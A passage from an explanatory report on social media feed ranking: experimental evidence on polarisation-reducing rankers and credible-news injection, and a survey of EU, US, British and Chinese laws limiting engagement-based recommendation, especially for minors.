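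| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

The polarisation index combines the thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer, the rankers shrank the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run American increase of 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that increase. The change in the thermometer gap is significant only at the 10% level, but the change in the combined index is significant at the usual 5% level.

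About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Whether that is good depends on why one worries about polarisation. Feeling cooler towards their own party might make people less willing to excuse its misconduct, but it doesn't make them like their opponents more.

The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, which raises the chance that one would look significant by luck. The polarisation result has a p-value of about 0.02, which does not meet the threshold of 0.005 under a strict correction for ten tests. The result is more credible because all five estimates point the same way and Piccardi and colleagues had already found something similar. In 2021, Levy also reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations by asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side.

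The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

### How much time the rankers cost

Participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the tiny pooled changes in time amount to falls of about 6.5% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a rise of 11% on X. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as small and conclude that economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier algorithms. That seems fair for X, but Facebook would surely regard a 6.5% loss as large.

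The pooled time figures may not describe all five rankers. They match the combined results for the two bridging rankers to within a thousandth of a minute, although Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X. The match probably arises because the analysis compares people on the same date who are also the same number of days into the experiment. The researchers gave the control group the bridging rankers' start date, but the other three rankers started about a month later. The results for individual rankers are therefore a better guide.

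The increase on X suggests that its ranking had not already maximised time on the site, because reordering posts could then only have reduced that time. X's formula gives weight to many actions besides viewing, which may have left room for viewing time to rise. Its ranking may also have favoured posts that win attention in the short run but make people less likely to return, as tabloid videos apparently did on YouTube.

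Another possible explanation is that people switched devices. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so someone who preferred the new feed might have used X more on a computer and less on a phone. Some of the fall on Facebook could likewise have come from people going back to the usual feed on their phones. Among participants who had used X for no more than five minutes a week beforehand, time on X didn't rise, and total time across the three sites fell. So for most people, a gain on X can't be expected to offset losses elsewhere.

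### What adding credible news did

Add News is the closest independent test of YouTube's policy of promoting authoritative sources. It drew on 95 outlets that two services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both rated highly reliable. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranker then chose stories similar to posts each person had recently received, and limited them to 15% of the person's daily feed.

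This produced the largest fall in polarisation of the five, though the difference from the others could be due to chance. No hostile post was demoted, which suggests that a platform could reduce polarisation a little without deciding which posts are harmful, though the platform would still have to decide which news outlets are credible.

Participants' news knowledge did not improve. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and a gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely. In each survey, the researchers showed participants five recent political headlines, some of them altered, and asked which events had really happened. Because the ranker matched stories to people's interests, a football fan may have received reliable football news and learned nothing that would help with those questions. People may also scroll past headlines without absorbing them. The result is a reason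 not to treat exposure to authoritative sources as evidence that viewers are better informed.

Add News also produced the largest decline in reported experiences. The survey asked whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered "bad for the world". An accurate report on a war could easily lower the feed's score on the last two questions. So the decline shows that a feed can become more reliable and less pleasant at the same time, not that the news was poor. A platform guided by watch time or satisfaction surveys might then remove the news again.

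Time on Facebook fell by about 7%, but there was no clear change on Reddit or X. These results are consistent with a moderate drop in time spent on one site, but they are limited evidence about YouTube or TikTok. The experiment classified posts by their text, and its rankers did not move videos without captions. Nobody has published a comparable test of credible news in a swipeable video feed.

### Switching the algorithm off

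A chronological feed is a much blunter change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) had users switch between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, the effects on engagement and political opinions were mixed, and feelings towards the other party didn't change. Guess and colleagues also found no significant change in those feelings in their Facebook and Instagram experiment.

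This fits the results from the more targeted rankers. A chronological feed removes quality rules as well as engagement ranking, and it keeps hostile posts from accounts that people follow, so its effects on polarisation may partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content and left most of the feed alone, so they had a better chance of detecting its effect.

### Why exposure changes more than attitudes

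Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the polarising posts but moved people's feelings by only two degrees. One reason is that a large percentage cut may involve few posts. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, about 17 of them polarising, so demotion removed roughly 15 a day, or a little over 100 in the week. Posts from repeat sources of misinformation are rarer still, and the Facebook experiment described earlier removed only about three a day.

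A person's feed is also only a small part of what they see. In the *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the extension recorded about eight and a half minutes of use a day across the three sites, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For someone who matched both figures, the rankers affected less than a tenth of their social media use, and none of the television they watched or the conversations they had.

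Many attitudes form over years, so a test of a week or even six months may miss most of the effect. However, the effects don't seem to have built up steadily over the periods studied. Six months of the new rankers changed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees, and perhaps half of that was greater warmth towards the other side. One week of demotion on X changed that warmth by 2.1 degrees. The comparison is rough because the experiments altered different content for different people, but steady accumulation should have produced a much larger effect after six months. Feelings may instead adjust to the current feed and then level off.

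Stray and colleagues say that users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their experiment probably measured the effect after users had adjusted. If so, the benefit would last as long as the ranking stayed in place, but it might disappear if the platform withdrew the rule, as Facebook did with many of its emergency measures.

Platforms have had more success improving specific experiences than general well-being, which also depends on health, work and family. Instagram found in 2020 that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, though no less common. Hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change to promote "meaningful social interactions", well-being was no different from that of a group who had gone six months without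 the change. One platform at the workshop said that it was possible to protect teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers but quite difficult to raise general well-being.

An average can also hide a large benefit to a small group. Suppose that limiting videos about dieting greatly improves the well-being of 2% of users, by half a standard deviation, and does nothing for anyone else. Average well-being would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 on that measure, so it would not have detected this benefit. It also included only adults, so it can't show whether such a limit protects teenagers.

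Researchers would have to identify the vulnerable group before the experiment and recruit enough of its members to detect this benefit. Looking for a group afterwards is less reliable, because with enough comparisons some group will appear to have changed by chance. For example, news knowledge in the *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among Republicans but not among Democrats. The rankers may have caused that drop, or it may be due to chance.

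### When everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed some users' feeds but did not intervene with the people who make the content. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reranked the feeds of fewer than 7,000 people, so a politician with a million followers on X would not have noticed any effect or had a reason to post differently. If X applied the same ranking to everyone, hostile posts would reach far fewer people, and the politician might write fewer of them.

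Creators respond to ranking. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had attracted high engagement.

Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that applying such a ranking to everyone would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. They also cite evidence that less polarised people share less polarising content, which would improve their friends' feeds too. Both effects are plausible, but creators could learn to express hostility in words that the classifier misses. The benefit might then shrink over time, and a test on a few thousand users wouldn't reveal this.

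Simulations can estimate some of the effects between users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models political and news discussion on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, based on what similar users have shared and how often each politician or news outlet posts. The other determines whether the user retweets them.

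Switching everyone in the model to a chronological feed made users retweet somewhat less but spread their attention over more sources. It also made the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlap more in every simulated month. Warnings about misinformation techniques and prompts to think about accuracy barely changed this overlap. A chronological feed could therefore make a debate less divided into separate audiences even if, as in the experiments on real users, it doesn't change how people feel about the other party.

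Pisani and colleagues also found a ranking that would increase engagement while improving the debate, but it increased variety and shared audiences only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did. Their model reproduces monthly changes in engagement well (a correlation of 0.86 with the real data), but changes in audience separation less well (0.61). It takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it can't show how politicians and outlets would adapt to a new ranking.

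A platform could measure that adaptation by introducing a rule in some countries or language communities before others and tracking what creators post in each. This test would be less precise than one on individual users, because there are far fewer countries than people and an election in one country could distort the results. But the rule would affect most of the audience of creators in the chosen countries, which would give them a reason to change what they make.

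## Laws that limit ranking by engagement

A law can require a company to explain its ranking and assess the risks, it can restrict the data that the ranker uses, or it can specify what may appear in the feed. The first kind of law requires a process, which a company can complete properly while a teenager still gets sixty diet videos in an evening. The other two require a result, which a regulator can check by looking at feeds.

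### What EU law already requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. A company can comply with a list of signals and a few sentences about their importance. For example, YouTube could write that quality can outweigh watch time without disclosing whether a borderline label halves a video's score or lowers it by 1%. The European Commission can check such a description by ordering a very large platform to explain how its recommender works and how the company tests it.

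Articles 34 and 35 also require very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks to minors (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Their measures must be effective, so the duty isn't purely procedural. But the law sets no maximum for the harmful or repetitive content that may remain, so the Commission has to argue in its case against TikTok that existing safeguards are not enough.

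Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. A regulator could test this with two groups of automated accounts, one that has watched football and one that has watched dieting videos. After all the accounts switch to the unprofiled feed, two football accounts should have no more videos in common than a football account and a dieting account do. If the overlap is 40% within each group but 10% between the groups, the platform is still using their histories.

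A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. The platform could show everyone in a country the videos that people there watch longest, much as YouTube once ranked by popularity. An unprofiled feed isn't necessarily more reliable either. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed contained a larger share of untrustworthy content than the ranked one. Article 38 gives people a useful way to opt out of personalisation, but it doesn't require source-quality or harm rules to override engagement.

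### The 2025 guidelines on minors

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that cover how platforms should apply this requirement to ranking. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the guidelines were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from users' explicit feedback.

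The guidelines define implicit signals as activity data used to infer preferences, such as viewing time and click-through rates. Platforms should use these signals for minors only after assessing whether doing so is in the child's best interests. They should prioritise explicit signals, such as chosen topics, survey answers and reports. They also shouldn't use data about behaviour outside the platform, or process so much data about behaviour on it that they capture most of what the child does there. The limit on data from the platform itself is hard to reconcile with a swiped feed that logs how long someone stays on every video.

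The boundary between the two categories is not entirely clear. The guidelines don't assign likes to either category, and a platform could reasonably count them as explicit. The explicit category also includes "other quality-based signals", although quality scores usually come from raters or a classifier, not the user.

Under the guidelines, platforms should also prevent recommendations of content that could put minors at risk, "particularly when encountered repeatedly", such as videos that promote dieting or trivialise depression. The same applies to content that users have flagged but nobody has reviewed. Holding back flagged videos protects children until the review, but it lets organised groups suppress videos they dislike by flagging them.

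Under the guideline, minors should be able to reset their feeds "completely and permanently", and their feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact". A regulator could test the effect of feedback as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok, by having accounts press "not interested" for a topic and later start watching it again. In some of their trials, the topic came back. Whether that would breach the guideline depends on what "lasting" means when a user's behaviour changes.

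Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the guidelines are not legally binding. A platform that ranks children's feeds mainly by watch time does not automatically break the law, and it can argue that other measures protect minors well enough. The European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate the guidelines during 2026.

### What the EU KIDS Act would change

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would turn some of these recommendations into binding rules protecting everyone under 18. According to *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026), Article 10 would require recommenders to give "priority and primary weight to explicit user-stated preferences". Platforms would have to turn off, by default, recommendations based on implicit signals from a minor's behaviour. They also couldn't use personal data from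 outside the service or suggest content that poses a risk to minors, including through repetition.

This default is narrower than a ban on ranking by engagement, because someone can change it. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, nevertheless lists "profiling-based recommender feeds" among the things the proposal would ban. Defaults still matter a great deal, because most people never change them. But platforms would have a commercial reason to encourage teenagers to turn watch-based recommendations back on, so the default's effect depends heavily on how platforms are allowed to ask.

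For those who do turn them on, "primary weight" may achieve less than it suggests. Suppose a platform uses

score = 0.6 × stated interest + 0.4 × predicted watching

and a teenager has chosen fitness as an interest. An ordinary workout video with predicted watching of 0.4 scores 0.76. An extreme diet video that the platform also files under fitness has predicted watching of 0.9 and scores 0.96. A cooking video with predicted watching of 1.0 scores only 0.40, because the teenager didn't choose cooking. Stated interest has the larger weight and decides which topic comes first, but watching decides which fitness video does.

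With implicit signals off, the two fitness videos tie at 0.60, and the platform needs another way to order them. It could use a quality score, which would give source and harm rules much more influence than they have now. It could also use total watch time among adults. As Rijo describes it, the default covers signals from a minor's behaviour, so the platform might still be able to use popularity among adults to rank a child's feed.

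The default setting is relatively easy to test. A regulator could open two accounts for 16-year-olds with the same stated interests and use one of them to watch sad videos twice as long as anything else. In the simplified TikTok example earlier, that habit raised sad videos from 5% of the feed to most of it. Under Article 10, both accounts should stay near 5%, or about 25 sad videos in 500, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 35. If the first account got 60, the platform would need to explain the difference.

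The rule on repeated exposure also requires a result, but one that is harder to judge. If it has no numerical limit, platforms and regulators will have to decide whether two diet videos in ten are acceptable, and whether someone recovering from an eating disorder needs a stricter limit. Article 10 would also require evaluation metrics for quality, safety and mental health. This is a process requirement, because a company could comply without acting on the metrics.

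Other articles would restrict product features other than the ranker. Article 9 would prohibit designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, and it names autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Because "likely" is enough, a regulator wouldn't have to prove intent. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection proposal, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

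Article 6 would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on risky services, and a recommender that uses profiling is one of the features that make a service risky. Parents could set up limited accounts for children aged 13 and 14, with at most an hour of use a day. Dreyer notes that the age limit would apply to almost all large platforms, since nearly every one has at least one of the listed features.

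The rules on ranking could also reach many adults. Galissaire explains that they would apply unless a platform had established that the user was over 18. An adult who declined an age check would therefore get the feed designed for minors. Some people would prefer that feed, but others would have to give up some privacy to keep the one they have. CCIA Europe, a technology lobbying group quoted by LaCasse, warns that collecting so much data on age and identity would attract criminals.

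### Who would have to prove it

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that under the proposal "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". Very large platforms would submit compliance plans and pay for independent audits, and the Commission could order corrections. LaCasse reports that investigations would have to finish within 90 days and that fines could reach 6% of global annual revenue.

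Moving the burden of proof to companies addresses a problem, because they hold the data that regulators need. But a compliance plan only describes a process, and auditors under the DSA have been reluctant to test recommenders. A plan would be more useful if it included the results of paired-account tests like the one above and the share of minors who had turned implicit signals back on.

Marsh (2026) argues in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking* that the Commission rushed the proposal and that its impact analysis has significant shortcomings. Marsh doesn't oppose limiting children's access or defend the current feeds. There is little evidence about what teenagers would see in a feed built mainly on stated interests. The FPF's *Youth Personalization Report* (2026) concludes that no single measure deals with every risk of personalisation and that each one introduces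 trade-offs.

The European Parliament may want stricter rules. In 2025, its members called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The ban would remove the option to turn them on. Public feedback on the proposal closed on 26 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the proposal before it becomes law.

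### American feed laws

American laws mostly restrict personalisation. In September 2026 California banned personalised feeds and autoplay for children under 16 (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). Penalties can reach $50,000 per child, and only the state can enforce the law (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). At the maximum penalty, wrongly showing a personalised feed to 10,000 children would cost a company $500 million, so even a low chance of detection could influence its decisions.

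From 25 January 2027, New York will require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing "addictive" feeds to anyone under 18, according to *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026). The law defines such feeds by their use of information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. Once a parent consents, this law no longer prevents the platform from ranking that child's feed by watch time.

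The US House of Representatives passed a bill on 29 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. The bill is also called the KIDS Act but is unrelated to the EU proposal. Platforms couldn't make a personalised algorithmic feed the default for minors under the bill, according to *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, a summary from Rep. Guthrie's office. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", and a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

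The definition in the bill's March committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers systems that rank content using a user's personal information, but not those that rely solely on language, town or age. A feed of the videos that 14-year-olds in Dallas watch longest might therefore fall outside it. The platform would no longer narrow each child's feed based on their own viewing, but it would still favour videos that hold attention.

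These laws also don't require a platform to prefer reliable sources or demote harmful videos. A teenager who follows twenty dieting accounts could get a feed of only dieting videos, in date order. The laws are easier to enforce than a quality rule because the state only has to check which data the ranker uses. The paired-account test works here too, if testers use one child's account to watch dieting videos and another to skip them.

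### Whether ranking is speech

The main legal objection to these laws in the United States is that deciding what to show people is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects from government control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited content moderation, the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument. The Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content standards.

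The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". A feed that ranks only by predicted watch time has the weakest claim to be speech, because no one at the company is judging what deserves attention. The more a platform overrides engagement, for example by demoting borderline videos and promoting authoritative ones, the stronger its claim and its legal defence against a law that restricts how it ranks.

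Real feeds combine both, so the question is hard to settle for all platforms at once. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a 2024 California law that required parental consent for addictive feeds. The court declined to block the feed rules as a whole, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works. Individual companies can still argue that their own feeds are expressive. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The ruling did not address the stricter 2026 ban.

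Supporters of feed laws reply that a ban on using a child's viewing history doesn't require a platform to favour particular opinions. The company can still publish any video and recommend it to everyone. This answers the charge of censorship well, though the platform loses a way of choosing what each person sees. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta employee who supports regulation, argues in *Meta’s Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that Meta's recent settlement shows such protections are feasible, but that the same terms would not survive constitutional review as a broad mandate.

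American legislatures can limit the use of watch time in ranking much more easily than they can require platforms to promote government-approved sources instead.

### Rules on what appears: Britain and China

Britain's Online Safety Act has had children's codes in force since 25 July 2025. Under these codes, platforms with a recommender and a significant risk of harmful content should exclude the most harmful material from children's feeds, including pornography and videos that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They can instead demote material in a second tier, such as violent content and dangerous stunts.

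The Act requires proportionate systems and processes designed to prevent children from encountering the worst material, although the wording of the codes suggests that platforms must achieve that result. A platform can also comply by using measures other than those in the codes. If its classifier misses one in five self-harm videos, Ofcom, the regulator, would have to judge whether the company could reasonably have done better, and a single such video in a child's feed wouldn't prove a breach.

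Ofcom could start by asking for the classifier's error rates, but the company often calculates those from videos it has already labelled. A better check would have independent reviewers label everything shown to a sample of children's accounts, including videos the classifier passed. The sample should also include accounts whose users linger on upsetting videos.

China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms go further, because the state defines what deserves promotion. Companies must uphold "mainstream" values and present content that reflects them in prominent places, such as the first screen and lists of trending searches. This promotes the content by reserving places for it, and an official can check compliance by opening the app. Companies whose recommenders can influence public opinion also have a procedural duty to register their algorithms with the government.

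Some of the other Chinese provisions resemble European ones. Users can turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and companies must not use algorithms that induce addiction or push content to minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour. But a government that can put medical advice above a popular falsehood can also put official news above accurate criticism. The Chinese rules show that a state can require platforms to override engagement, and the earlier objection about who decides what counts as quality is much more serious in China because users there can't move to a platform that the rules don't cover.

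### Measuring whether a law changed children's feeds

To measure the effect of the British codes, researchers need records from before 25 July 2025. They could run accounts with the same declared ages and viewing habits before and after that date, and have reviewers label the videos without knowing when each one appeared. A simple comparison could still mislead, because the codes took effect just as many British schools were starting their summer holidays, when children watch and post different things.

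A comparison country would help:

effect = (UK after − UK before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose harmful videos fall from 8% to 3% of British children's feeds, and from 8% to 6% in a comparison country. The estimated effect of the codes is then a drop of 3 percentage points, which is the 5-point British drop minus the 2-point drop elsewhere. Ireland would be a poor comparison because the EU published its guidelines on minors in the same month. If platforms introduce the British changes worldwide, any country would be a poor comparison, because the calculation would assume that the improvement there would have happened without the codes.

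Researchers also need to know what share of children the platform treats as children. If a filter removes 90% of harmful videos for accounts listed as children's, but 40% of children have accounts that list them as adults, it removes only 54% of the harmful videos children would otherwise see, assuming both groups would see equal amounts without it. This appears to be a serious problem. LaCasse reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner found teenagers getting around the country's social media ban fairly easily. Britain has since announced a ban for under-16s too, which will make later comparisons harder because the children who remain on a platform after a ban may differ from those who were there before.
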